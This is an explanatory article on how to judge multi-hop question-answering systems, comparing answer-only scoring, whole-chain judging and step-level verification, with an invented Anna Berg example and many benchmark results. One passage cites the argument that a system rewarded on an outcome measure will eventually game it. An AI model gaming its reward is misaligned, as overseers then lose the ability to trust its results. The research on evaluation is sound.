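# Judging reasoning across many documents by its answer or step by step

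## What reasoning across documents is and three ways to check it

Multi-hop question answering means answering a question by combining facts from separate documents, none of which contains the answer on its own. People do it when they look up who directed a film and then where that director was born. AI systems do it in search engines, research assistants that write cited reports, and agents, which are programs that run their own searches over many steps. These systems are hard to supervise because part of the reasoning doesn't appear in any document.

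Reasoning across documents has four stages. The system retrieves passages, usually by turning the question or part of it into a search query. It then reads them and picks out facts, combines the facts, and concludes with an answer. The stages often repeat. For example, the system has to find out who directed a film before it can search for the director's birthplace. A hop is a step that needs a new fact, usually from another document. The chain is the written reasoning that leads from the documents to the answer, and an agent's trajectory is the full record of its plans, searches, pages read, notes and answer.

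Researchers often skip retrieval and give the model a fixed set of passages that mixes useful ones with distractors. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, sampled questions from three standard Wikipedia-based test sets. Typically, two of the ten passages supplied with a HotpotQA question were useful, compared with three of twenty for MuSiQue, a harder set.

### The Anna Berg example

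In an invented example, a system has to find the founding year of the university where the designer of the Halden Bridge studied. Its search returns three documents. Document A names Anna Berg as the bridge's designer. Document B is about an Anna Berg who studied at Norvik University. Document C gives 1911 as Norvik's founding year. The system answers 1911 and writes out its chain of reasoning.

| Step | Kind | Rests on | Supported? |
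|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Anna Berg designed the Halden Bridge | source step | Document A | yes |
| 2. Anna Berg studied at Norvik University | source step | Document B | yes |
| 3. The designer of the Halden Bridge studied at Norvik University | bridging step | Documents A and B | no |
| 4. Norvik University dates from 1911 | source step | Document C | yes |
| 5. The designer's university dates from 1911 | bridging step | steps 3 and 4 | only if step 3 is |

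A source step restates the content of one document. A bridging step combines the contents of separate documents into a claim that no single document states. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026), a system that checks steps while a model is still writing them, makes nearly the same distinction in its instructions to the model. One kind of step takes one explicit fact from a single passage, and the other makes one inference from earlier steps without looking up anything new.

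Each of the three documents contains the fact cited to it, but none shows that the two Anna Bergs are the same woman, which step 3 requires. Step 3 would be supported if Document B listed the bridge among her works, or if both documents gave the same birth date and home town. The shared name makes it more likely that they are the same person, especially if the name is rare. Someone in a hurry might reasonably assume they are, but the name alone doesn't prove it.

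Step 5 is hard to label because it follows from steps 3 and 4, but one of those steps is bad. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, leave the correctness of a logical step undefined once an earlier logical step has failed. Chu and colleagues require an inference to follow from the evidence or from earlier sound steps, so step 5 would fail too. Under either convention the chain is unsound, because a sound chain needs support for every step that matters.

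### Supported and true

A step is supported if it follows from the documents and the earlier steps, without outside knowledge. Chu and colleagues let their annotators use general knowledge to understand a passage but not to supply a missing fact. A supported step can still be false, as step 4 would be if Document C contained a misprint and Norvik really dated from 1921. A step can also be true but unsupported, as step 3 would be if the two Bergs were the same woman.

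True but unsupported steps are common. One benchmark question that Kwon and colleagues examined asks for the film that won Lauren Bacall's spouse his only Oscar. The passages cover Humphrey Bogart's Oscar for *The African Queen* and a radio series in which he starred with Bacall, but not their marriage, which film fans can fill in from memory. Jacovi and colleagues built a dataset of labelled steps from the answers of three older language models, including GPT-3. They checked by hand 40 steps for which a Wikipedia search had found no support, and 21 were true. For 13 of those 21, the passages were relevant, but a reader needed extra knowledge or reasoning to get from them to the step. For another six, the search had fetched the wrong passages. So an "unsupported" label is rather weak evidence that a step is false, at least when the search is imperfect.

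The gap in the Anna Berg example also occurs in test sets. Another question that Kwon and colleagues flagged asks where the creator of the *Allegory of Isabella d'Este's Coronation* died, and the answer key gives Mantua. The creator was Lorenzo Costa the Elder, but the passage for the second hop is about his grandson, Lorenzo Costa the Younger, a native of Mantua. The Elder also died in Mantua, so the answer is correct even though the passage is about the wrong man.

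How often this happens depends on the test set. Chu and colleagues had screeners read 1,300 benchmark questions with their passages and reference answers, without seeing any model's response. The screeners rejected 434. For 165 of those, about one in eight of the whole sample, the relevant facts were there but a necessary link between them was missing. MuSiQue supplied 345 of the 434 rejected questions, so a sample with fewer MuSiQue questions would probably have a lower rejection rate.

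Combining information from different sources incorrectly has already caused harm outside benchmarks. In December 2025 Google's AI-generated search summary falsely described the Cape Breton fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender. It had blended his biography with that of another man with the same last name, The Globe and Mail reported in *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025). A First Nation north of Halifax read the summary and cancelled his concert, then apologised when the error came out.

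### Three verdicts on 1911

A judge is a person or model that gives a verdict on an answer, a chain or a step. Three kinds of judge could check the Anna Berg answer.

Outcome-only judging compares the final answer with a reference answer and ignores how the system reached it. If the system answers "1911" and the answer key also has 1911, the verdict is "correct", and a program can make that comparison with very little computation. The designer may have studied at Norvik, or at another university that also dates from 1911. The person who wrote the key may also have linked the same documents through the same name, in which case the key and the system share a mistake. A right final answer that rests on at least one unsupported or wrong step is a flawed-but-correct answer, and outcome-only judging cannot distinguish it from any other right answer. Most of the effort goes into producing the key,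 and a question that nobody has answered before has no key to judge against.

Whole-chain judging gives one verdict on the full written chain. The judge gets the question, the five steps, the answer and, in the better set-ups, the documents. This takes one careful reading of everything. The verdict on the Anna Berg chain is hard to predict. A judge who mainly checks citations will accept it, because the citations are correct and the repeated name hides the join between documents, but a judge who checks at step 3 which Anna Berg Document B concerns will reject it. Without the documents, even a careful judge has little evidence of the problem, because the chain has already changed "an Anna Berg" to "Anna Berg".

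Step-level verification judges each step separately against the evidence that step needs. A verifier, a judge built to check single steps or claims against evidence, gets step 1 with Document A, step 2 with Document B, and step 3 with both. Steps 1, 2 and 4 pass. Step 3 should fail, because the verifier only has to decide whether these two passages establish that the bridge's designer went to Norvik, and they don't. Under the weakest-link rule, which accepts a chain only if its lowest-scored step is accepted, the whole chain then fails, even if 1911 is the right year. But whoever supervises the system learns which step to investigate, and a biography of the bridge's designer would probably settle it.

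This depends on the set-up. A verifier given step 3 with only Document B may well pass it, since someone named Anna Berg did study at Norvik. A system may also go straight from the bridge to the university, leaving no step 3 to check.

Five verdicts also take more work than one. Kwon and colleagues ran their checker, which they trained from the small open model Qwen3-8B, on 3,000 questions. It processed 100.4 million of the whole system's 144.2 million tokens (word fragments), about 70%. Most of those tokens came from repeated passages. By storing the computation for repeated text, a shortcut human judges don't have, they cut the checker's new work to 5.0 million tokens, less than half of the 10.9 million that the answering model needed.

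### Where the contrast comes from

Experiments comparing answers and steps began with training models on mathematics, where outcome supervision rewards a right final answer and process supervision rewards right steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two on school word problems with a 70-billion-parameter model. The error rates were nearly equal, with 23.5% of answers wrong after training on final answers alone and 22.3% wrong after training on written-out human solutions. The final-answer labels needed only one to four tokens per question, while the written solutions needed hundreds. But among solutions with right answers, 19.8% from the answer-trained model contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% from the model trained on human solutions, though both estimates have wide ranges because the raters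 disagreed. For example, one solution correctly counted 12 face masks over two days after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, then found a clearer advantage for steps on harder problems, using models derived from GPT-4. They trained one scoring model on about 800,000 human verdicts on single steps and another on final answers, then used each to pick the best solution from a pool. On recent science and mathematics exams, the step-trained scorer picked a right solution 72.9% of the time and the answer-trained one 63.8%. Because the two training sets differed in size and selection, the team repeated the comparison on smaller models with identical solutions, and the step-trained scorer again did better. They said it was unknown how far the result would apply beyond mathematics.

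A few months before the first of these papers, Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) made a broader case for supervising process. Ought, a research organisation that also ran an experiment with human judges, defined process-based systems as ones that break a task into parts people can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning steps. It argued for them first because the outcomes of long-range forecasts and policy decisions arrive too late to score, or never arrive. Its second reason was that a system rewarded on an outcome measure will eventually game the measure if that is easier than doing the job. Ought's main illustration was a literature review, which is a form of reasoning across documents. Someone deciding whether to take iron supplements searches for studies, checks whether each was a randomised trial with similar subjects, discards those that fail and combines the rest. There is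 no answer key, so the only reason to trust the conclusion is how the person reached it. *The spectrum* reported no experiment to support this argument, and Ought conceded that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end on outcomes had beaten the more structured ones.

### Why documents differ from mathematics

A school mathematics problem normally supplies all the facts, so checking a step mostly means checking whether it follows. When the facts come from documents, a step can follow logically from claims that the documents don't support. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a chain that puts the population of Texas at 39.53 million and that of California at 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas is bigger. The conclusion follows from the figures, but the Texas figure is wrong. They had annotators judge logic and grounding separately, and told those judging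 logic to assume that every stated fact was true. They found that 77.3% of the chains contained a step without full support, while 18.5% contained a logical error. The first figure probably overstates the problem, because many unsupported steps turned out to be true.

Step 3 of the Anna Berg chain is hard to classify under that division. The facts it draws on are grounded, and the inference is valid if we assume the two women are the same person. Chu and colleagues count an unproved link between entities as an invalid inference, but an annotator who assumes all the facts, including that the women are the same person, would mark the step valid.

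A step can also be grounded but useless. If Document A adds that the bridge opened in 1974, a step restating this is fully supported but doesn't help identify the university. Jacovi and colleagues do not penalize a chain for such a step, and in their data 98.6% of steps were relevant anyway. Kwon and colleagues count off-topic and repeated steps as errors. Structural faults in the reasoning, mainly these two, made up 64.1% of what their checker flagged. The two figures are not comparable, because the first describes all steps and the second only flagged ones. Mathematical solutions also include useless steps, but twenty mostly irrelevant passages offer many more true things to say that don't help answer the question.

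Lucky right answers are also more likely with questions over documents than in mathematics. Uesato and colleagues expected correct answers and correct steps to go together more closely in mathematics than elsewhere, because a wrong step there usually makes the answer wrong. If the question is which of two films is older, a guess is right half the time. Relatives who share a name may also share a town, as the Costas did, so confusing them can still lead to the right answer.

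In mathematics, there are also ways to label steps without paying people for each one, but they transfer badly to reasoning across documents. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes the main alternative to human labels, in which a model finishes the solution many times from a given step and the step is scored by how often the answer is right. In the Anna Berg example, this method would probably reward the bad step, because most continuations from step 3 would end at 1911, and step 3 would get a high score if 1911 is the answer in the key. *LeanPRM* instead takes its labels from Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks proofs. Lean could confirm that step 5 follows from steps 3 and 4, but it cannot check whether Documents A and B describe the same woman.

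## Judging only the final answer

Outcome-only judging needs a question, a reference answer and a rule for deciding whether the system's answer matches the reference. The strictest common rule is exact match, which accepts an answer only if its text is identical to the reference, usually after converting both to lowercase and removing punctuation. A softer rule, F1, gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the answer's words found in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words found in the answer, F1 is 2PR/(P + R). Many researchers now ask a language model whether the two answers mean the same thing.

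Suppose the reference is "University of Norvik" and the system answers "Norvik University". Exact match gives no credit. The answer contains two of the reference's three words and no others, so its F1 is 0.8. But the wrong answer "University of Halden" still gets 0.67. A competent model judge would accept the first answer and reject the second.

The choice of scoring rule can matter more than the choice of model. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 967 four-hop questions, with reasoning before each answer. The model picked the right option out of four 71% of the time. When it had to write the answer, it scored 27% on exact match and 44 on F1. Part of the difference comes from wording and part from the options, since a random pick is right a quarter of the time. Reasoning before answering raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's multiple-choice score from 55% to 73% but lowered its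 exact match score from 21% to 15%.

In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge because exact match would reject "Nolan" when the reference is "Christopher Nolan". They reported good agreement with human verdicts on 200 examples (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They reported the same kappa for a second judge with a different task, so it is unclear whether they checked both judges.

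Benchmarks for search agents mostly score the final answer, as Sang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *SearchAtlas*. The widely used BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that are hard to solve but have short, easily verified answers, according to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025). The question writers start with an entity and list clues that together fit nothing else. *BrowseMaster* (2025) used model judges for BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart and three other benchmarks.

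*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) uses GPT-4.1 as the judge, with a grading prompt adapted from BrowseComp. The judge gets the question, the agent's response and the reference answer, but none of the pages the agent read. The judge's instructions are to compare the two answers without trying to solve the problem, and to allow a small margin of error for numbers.

Judging only the final answer is appealing partly for practical reasons. On BrowseComp, Sang and colleagues found that one agent typically ran about 6 searches per question and another about 100. Comparing a short answer with the reference answer takes far less work than reading a hundred sets of search results, and it scores both agents on the same scale.

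Scoring answers only as right or wrong gives a wrong answer the same score as an admission of ignorance, so an agent may as well guess. Rousseau and colleagues added a category for such admissions. When every document was irrelevant, Search-R1, a small open agent, gave wrong answers 79% of the time. The small GPT-5 models they tested mostly failed by abstaining or running out of searches.

### What a right answer says about the chain

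How much a right answer reveals about the chain depends on three numbers. Let s be the share of chains that are sound, a the share of sound chains that end in the right answer, and g the share of unsound chains that do. The value of a can fall below 1 because, for example, a document may contain an error. Bayes' rule then gives the share of right answers with a sound chain behind them:

P(sound | correct) = sa / (sa + (1 − s)g)

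Suppose 600 of 1,000 chains are sound (s = 0.6), and 95% of the sound chains end in the right answer (a = 0.95). That gives 570 right answers from sound chains. If 30% of the 400 unsound chains also end in the right answer (g = 0.3), they add 120 more, so about 83% of the 690 right answers come from sound chains. If only 2% of the unsound chains do (g = 0.02), they add 8, and about 99% of the 578 right answers come from sound chains.

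A right answer multiplies the odds that the chain is sound by a/g, which is about 3 in the first case and 48 in the second. If g equals a, the odds don't change. The result also depends on the share of chains that are sound to begin with. If only a fifth are, a right answer raises the probability of a sound chain to 44% with the first value of g and 92% with the second.

Outcome-only judging therefore works best on questions whose answers are hard to guess. If unsound chains almost never reach the right answer, checking the steps behind right answers would reveal few problems and take much more work. BrowseComp's questions about obscure entities are designed to be hard to guess. Yes/no questions are at the other extreme, because a coin toss gives g = 0.5.

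But g also depends on why a chain is unsound. Some unsound chains contain a false step and reach the right answer by luck. In others, every step is true, but the documents don't support one of them. If the two Anna Bergs are the same woman, the unsupported step 3 leads to the right year every time, however hard 1911 is to guess. Obscure answers make luck rare, but they do much less to prevent models from reaching the right answer through correct assumptions and remembered facts. Such assumptions and facts probably become more common as models learn more.

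### Shortcuts in the older test sets

Researchers found around 2019 that many multi-hop questions had a high g because a system could skip a hop. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) gave HotpotQA questions to a model that read each question's ten paragraphs separately, so it could not combine facts from two of them. It scored 67 on F1, while the best systems of the time scored just under 70.

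One question asked for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve was set up to protect. A system was meant to find out that the reserve protects the bonobo, then look up the bonobo's former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs described an animal, so a system could take the name from there without finding out what the reserve protects.

People could also answer questions with part of the evidence missing. Min and colleagues withheld one of the two useful paragraphs for 200 bridge questions, in which the first hop identifies something that the second hop asks about. Human F1 fell only from 87 to 82. They also sorted 100 bridge questions by hand and found that 27 required both hops. Another 35 could be solved in one hop because the distractor paragraphs were too weak, and 26 because the question contained more clues than it needed. Of the rest, 8 were single-hop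 questions all along and 4 had faulty reference answers.

Better distractors helped less than expected. When the team chose distractor paragraphs that led its model to wrong answers, F1 dropped from 67 to 47, but retraining the model on similar paragraphs raised it to 60.

HotpotQA also has comparison questions, some of which ask for a yes or no (*HotpotQA*, 2018). On comparisons that required both facts, the single-paragraph model scored 54, close to chance. So the shortcut didn't work there, but guessing still earns about half the marks.

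Those experiments showed that a model could take shortcuts, but not how much the leading models' scores depended on them. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test for this. A system uses what the paper calls disconnected reasoning when it handles the supporting facts separately and never uses one to select another. In the paper's example, the question is which country gained independence when the Cold War started. The proper way to answer is to find that the Cold War started in 1947, then look for a country that became independent that year. But only one of the supplied facts mentions a country's independence with a date, so a system can answer "India" without knowing when the Cold War began.

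The test runs the model twice, each time with a different part of the supporting facts removed, and keeps the more confident of the two answers. The model therefore never gets all the facts together. XLNet, then a recent large model, had an F1 score of 72 with nothing removed, and only about 18 of those points required connecting the facts. The other 54 or so are an upper limit on how much the model scored without connecting them, because it may have connected facts even where it didn't need to.

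The same team then built *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), a test set meant to block such shortcuts. If a model gets each hop right with probability p, it gets through k hops with probability at most p^k. If it attempts only the last hop, it succeeds with some probability r, which doesn't fall as the question gets longer. With p = 0.8, working through four hops succeeds at most 41% of the time, so a shortcut with r = 0.5 would do better. The team aimed to make r smaller than p^k.

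MuSiQue joined single-hop questions into chains of two to four hops. It used trained models to remove pairs whose second question could be answered with the first answer blanked out, and it also removed questions that could be answered without the passages. A single-hop model scored about 30 F1 points lower on the resulting 25,000 questions than on earlier datasets.

Joining questions automatically can leave out a link between the passages. Kwon and colleagues had a language model search the passages for a complete path to each reference answer. It found none for 14% of MuSiQue's validation questions, compared with 3% for HotpotQA. When a link really is missing, the right answer can only come from an unsound chain, so blocking shortcuts doesn't guarantee that a right answer came from a sound one.

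### Answers from memory

Those shortcut studies tested models that are long out of date. Current models know far more, and researchers can estimate how much that raises g by testing them without the documents. Rousseau and colleagues gave eleven systems 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, which pairs BrowseComp questions with a fixed set of documents, without letting them search. On HotpotQA, scores ranged from 19% for DR-Tulu, a small open research agent, to 69% for GPT-5-mini at its highest reasoning effort. GPT-5-mini answered 89% of the comparison questions and 63% of the bridge questions correctly. On BrowseComp-Plus, no system scored above 2%.

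In another test, the team let the agents search but replaced the results with documents containing false facts. A right answer then has to come from something other than the documents, so the score measures g almost directly. GPT-5-mini at medium effort still got 60% right on HotpotQA, and every system got at least 10%. On BrowseComp-Plus, the scores were almost zero. The team concluded that anyone evaluating search agents on HotpotQA should also test them without search.

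The low BrowseComp-Plus scores come from small models, though. Rousseau and colleagues attributed them to the documents being too recent for current models to know. That can't be the whole explanation, because *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that six larger models from spring 2026 answered between 20% and 45% of BrowseComp questions without any tools. These figures count a question as answered if any of four attempts was right, so the single-attempt rate could be as low as a quarter of that.

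An agent's g when it searches can differ from its no-tools score. *LiveBrowseComp* also tested the models on BrowseComp-Plus with a working search tool but none of the documents that supported the answer. On average they got 6% right, again over four attempts, compared with 26% without any tools. The irrelevant results seem to have led them away from answers they would otherwise have given. This suggests g is low, perhaps 0.06 or less, for agents that search and find nothing useful. It is probably higher for agents that find most of the evidence and fill in the rest from memory.

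An agent can start from memory and still reason soundly. More than half of the agents' queries in *LiveBrowseComp* contained ideas that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. If an agent guesses a film and then finds pages that confirm every clue, its reasoning is sound. Confirming only some of the clues may also be sufficient, because, as *FORT-Searcher* (2026) points out, a subset of them can be enough to identify the answer. An agent goes wrong when it stops while several candidates still fit and picks the one it remembers.

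Benchmark makers can lower g by choosing questions that models can't answer from memory. *SearchArt* (2026), a method for generating training questions, removes or downgrades any question that a model answers without search in at least one of several attempts. *LiveBrowseComp* introduced 335 questions that each depend on a fact published in the previous 90 days, and left out widely reported events. Without tools, every model tested scored below 2%. With search, eleven models scored 28% to 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's. The questions need to be replaced regularly, because newer models will train on pages from those 90 days.

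### Counting flawed-but-correct answers

A more direct approach is to count the faulty chains behind right answers. Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of LLM's "Spurious" Correct Answers*, had GPT-4 write down the facts behind each answer and checked them by hand. GPT-4 had no documents, so they counted false facts rather than unsupported ones. In one case it dated Ivan Foster's birth to 1934 instead of 1943, but still answered correctly that Ian Paisley, born in 1926, was older. In another it named the wrong father for Ernest Gottlieb, but still gave the father's correct birthplace.

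Nearly a third of the correct answers on 2WikiMultihopQA, another Wikipedia-based dataset, relied on a false claim. The share was a quarter on a Japanese dataset and about 14% on HotpotQA. More than 90% of these answers were to questions that involved a comparison.

Ishii and colleagues and Mo and colleagues published counts detailed enough to calculate s, a and g. The two studies define a "good chain" differently. Ishii's team counts a chain as good if it contains only true facts, while Mo's team counts it as good if the retrieved passages seemed to contain the fact needed at every hop.

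| Questions | Model | s | a | g | Right answers with a good chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (Ishii) | GPT-4 | 51% | 98% | 16% | 86% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (Ishii) | GPT-4 | 39% | 100% | 30% | 68% |
| HotpotQA, number comparisons only (Ishii) | GPT-4 | 73% | 100% | 71% | 81% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, number comparisons only (Ishii) | GPT-4 | 40% | 100% | 78% | 46% |
| MuSiQue (Mo) | GPT-4.1-mini | 23% | 69% | 47% | 30% |

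For comparisons of numbers or dates, g is well above the 50% that guessing would give, because a date that is wrong by a few years usually leaves the order unchanged. Ishii and colleagues were puzzled that flawed-but-correct answers made up only 17% of all answers to HotpotQA's number comparisons, when the other three sets they tried had between 37% and 47%. The table suggests that g was about as high for HotpotQA as elsewhere, but GPT-4 got the facts right more often, so fewer answers could be right by luck. This explanation is tentative, because each set had 30 questions and only seven of the HotpotQA ones involved a false fact.

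The MuSiQue row is more recent and covers about 2,400 questions, answered with documents provided. Mo and colleagues trained a classifier to flag each hop for which the retrieved passages seemed to lack the needed fact. GPT-4.1-mini was right on 69% of the questions with no flagged hop, 53% of those with one, and 45% of those with two. Seven in ten of its right answers were to questions with at least one flagged hop, which is a lot for a test set built to block shortcuts.

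That figure is probably too high. The classifier was trained on labels from a model judge but agreed with that judge on only 79% of hops. Such errors misclassify some good and bad chains, which makes a and g look closer together than they are. GPT-4.1-mini may also have reached some answers without needing the missing fact.

In *StepGap*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a checker that looks for reasoning steps without adequate evidence and ran it on 82 chains from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Only 13 of the chains ended in the right answer, and the checker flagged a gap in 12 of those 13.

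Thirteen cases are too few to show that nearly all right answers come from flawed reasoning, since the 95% confidence interval for the true flagging rate runs from about 64% to almost 100%. Many of the flags may also be false alarms. People had labelled the same 181 steps, and 29% of the checker's flags fell on steps where they saw no gap. Together with the other published rates, this implies that the checker flagged roughly four in ten sound steps. The chains averaged about two steps each, so if the checker's mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag about two-thirds of sound two-step chains.

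The checker also flagged 56 of the 69 wrong answers (81%), a lower rate than for the right ones. Of the 14 chains it passed, only one had a right answer. Some of the others may have correctly reported that the evidence didn't settle the question, which the checker accepts as a valid step. The flags are still a poor guide to how many of the 13 right answers had sound chains. In a hand count of similar size, *Cofca* (2024) found wrong intermediate answers behind about 4 of 20 right answers from GPT-4.

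Results from search agents are more favourable to outcome-only judging. Sang and colleagues took 1,350 trajectories from five agents on BrowseComp and two similar benchmarks, and turned them into graphs showing which search results fed into later queries and into the answer. They scored each graph on whether the evidence was suitably structured and covered the clues in the question, and on how far the agent relied on unchecked memory. When they compared two trajectories from the same agent, one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer, the one with the right answer scored better about 85% of the time. Right answers therefore usually came with well-organised evidence, although the scores don't test whether each step is supported. The exceptions included right answers that depended on unverified memory and wrong answers with coherent evidence about the wrong target.

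## How model judges treat missing steps when they read a whole chain

A judge that reads the whole chain may catch correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning. But a model judge may fill in a missing premise without mentioning it. Step 3 of the Anna Berg chain, for example, relies on the unstated premise that the two women are the same person. The judge may have learned from its training data that they are. The conclusion may be so plausible that the judge accepts it without checking for evidence. Or the judge may mistake smooth prose for an inference because each step repeats a name from the step before.

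The remedy depends on why the premise is missing. A judge that never received Document B needs the document. A judge that has the document but relies on its own knowledge needs better instructions, or a different model should replace it. Sometimes the documents contain the premise but the chain doesn't cite it, and then the judge may be right to pass the step.

### When the judge doesn't have the source

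Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had model judges check the same text with and without its source, changing nothing else. In one case, a user wanted to know what a second-storey addition typically costs, and the system answered that the passages it had retrieved didn't settle the question. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When given the passages, the judge pointed to one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

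A larger comparison used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven datasets in which people have labelled whether a document supports a claim. The measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags and the share of supported claims that it accepts. Guessing scores 0.5. Without the documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.565 and 0.587. With the documents, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795. Access to the documents affected the score far more than the choice of judge did, even though the most expensive of the three costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

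Giving the judge the documents reduced both kinds of error. The share of supported claims it wrongly flagged fell from 43% to 15%. Together with the balanced accuracies, these figures imply that it accepted about four in ten unsupported claims without the documents and more than a quarter with them. A judge without the source is therefore close to guessing on both supported and unsupported claims. The source did more to prevent false alarms than to catch unsupported claims.

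The judge also needs the right source. Kumar and colleagues tested a judge on RAGTruth, a set of answers written from retrieved passages in which people have marked the errors. When the judge was given passages from a different question, it made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no passages and 7.5 with the right ones. With only the three sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the source, it found 91% of the marked errors, compared with 93% with the full source, but raised slightly more false alarms. This result may not carry over to bridging steps, which need sentences from at least two documents. Having the source also helped little when it was very long, raising balanced accuracy on long-document summaries only from 0.689 to 0.700.

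Kumar and colleagues work for a company, Hosho. They tested 81 quantitative predictions drawn from a theory of control systems, and only 32 met the threshold they had set in advance. The LLM-AggreFact comparison doesn't depend on that theory, since it uses labels from human annotators.

Adding more judges doesn't make up for a missing source either. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, changed a number or a name in true statements and showed the results to a panel of three small open models. All three accepted the same false statement more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent, by a factor of 3 for changed numbers and 18 for changed names. When the panel had a trusted reference text, it never unanimously accepted a false statement.

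### When the judge relies on its own knowledge

A model judge may rely on what it learned in training even when it has the text it should grade against. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, swapped correct reference answers for wrong ones and told thirteen model judges to grade strictly against the reference. The judges often rejected answers that matched the swapped reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge dropped from 98.5% to 49.8%. Accuracy hardly changed when the swapped reference agreed with the judge's own answer, so the judges were able to do the task itself.

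Here the judges rejected answers that the text supported, which is the opposite of filling a gap. But it shows that a judge's own knowledge can override a text it was told to follow. The same tendency would let a true but unsupported step pass, because the judge would check whether the step is true, not whether the documents establish it.

Hiding names is one way to detect reliance on memory. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) replaced names in claims with placeholders and found that models rejected some true claims they had accepted with full confidence when the names were visible. Masking also removes information, so memory may not explain the whole change, but a control model with nothing to recall moved in the opposite direction. The experiment told the models to answer from their own knowledge, so it doesn't show them using memory against instructions. The method would still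 suit a chain judge. If the bridge, the designer and the university get new names in both the chain and the documents, the verdict should stay the same because the evidence hasn't changed.

Plausibility can have a similar effect even when the judge doesn't know the fact. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) asked open models from the Qwen and Gemma families whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and found that their verdicts partly depended on how believable the conclusion was. Adding a pattern of internal activity associated with plausibility could also flip a model's verdict on validity. This is fairly strong evidence that plausibility causes some of these errors, at least in those models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found the same bias in most of the models it tested.

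The evidence that judges mistake fluency for inference is weaker. In *VERITYGATE* (2026), a judge comparing pairs of texts preferred fluent but ungrounded versions to versions that had passed a check against the evidence. But the judge wasn't given the evidence, which could also explain this preference. It also chose the first text in the pair 83% of the time.

### When the chain leaves out a rule

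Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, studied chains in which every premise has a label, which makes a missing one easy to spot. They generated 900 logic problems, each with a list of facts and rules and a conclusion to prove. Models wrote as many proofs as they could and cited the facts and rules behind each step. A language model translated each step into formal logic, using only the premises that the step cited. Prover9, a program that searches for logical proofs, tested whether each step followed from its cited premises and whether the final conclusion followed from the premises used in the whole proof.

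In the worked case, a proof by the open model QwQ-32B derives "Controlled" from "Operational" and "Dispensers" (all three are short labels for full sentences). Rule 5 of the problem allows this inference, but the step doesn't cite it. Prover9 rejected the step, and the model judges passed it. Wu and colleagues concluded that model judges put plausibility above strict entailment and may fill in a missing rule from the context or from their own knowledge.

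Rule 5 is on the problem's list, though, so the step follows from the material supplied and only its citation is incomplete. In the Anna Berg chain, the missing premise isn't in any of the documents. A judge that habitually fills in missing premises makes a harmless mistake about Rule 5 but a serious one about Anna Berg.

Wu and colleagues also compared each method's verdicts with human labels. The model judges had reference proofs, while the prover method didn't need any.

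| Method | Agreement with people, per step | Agreement with people, per proof |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning, as judge | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as translator, plus Prover9 | 97.6% | 94.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as translator, plus Prover9 | 98.8% | 95.2% |

In the table, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is both the weakest judge and the best translator. It evidently parsed the steps well enough to translate them into logic, so most of its errors as a judge were probably about whether the steps followed.

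These figures don't separate steps that the judges wrongly passed from steps that they wrongly failed. The evidence that judges fill gaps therefore comes from the case analysis, and the table doesn't show how often they do it. The four people who labelled the steps were also co-authors. The problems are synthetic, with clean rules and no ambiguity. In the Anna Berg chain, by contrast, the translator would have to give the two women either one symbol or two. If it gave them one, Prover9 would pass step 3.

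Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, deleted a required calculation from worked solutions to school mathematics problems and asked four small or mid-sized open models whether the answer followed. The models passed between 78% and 99% of the incomplete solutions and flagged at most 3.3% of the intact ones.

Many of those passes may be defensible, as Madiraju points out, because the judges had to decide whether the answer followed, not whether every step was written down. Another of his experiments supports this. When he deleted one intermediate value from a chain and let the smallest of the four models continue, the model still reached the right answer 42% of the time if the value came early in the chain and 98% if it came late. A reader can often work out a missing calculation from the numbers around it, but can't work out the identity of Anna Berg that way.

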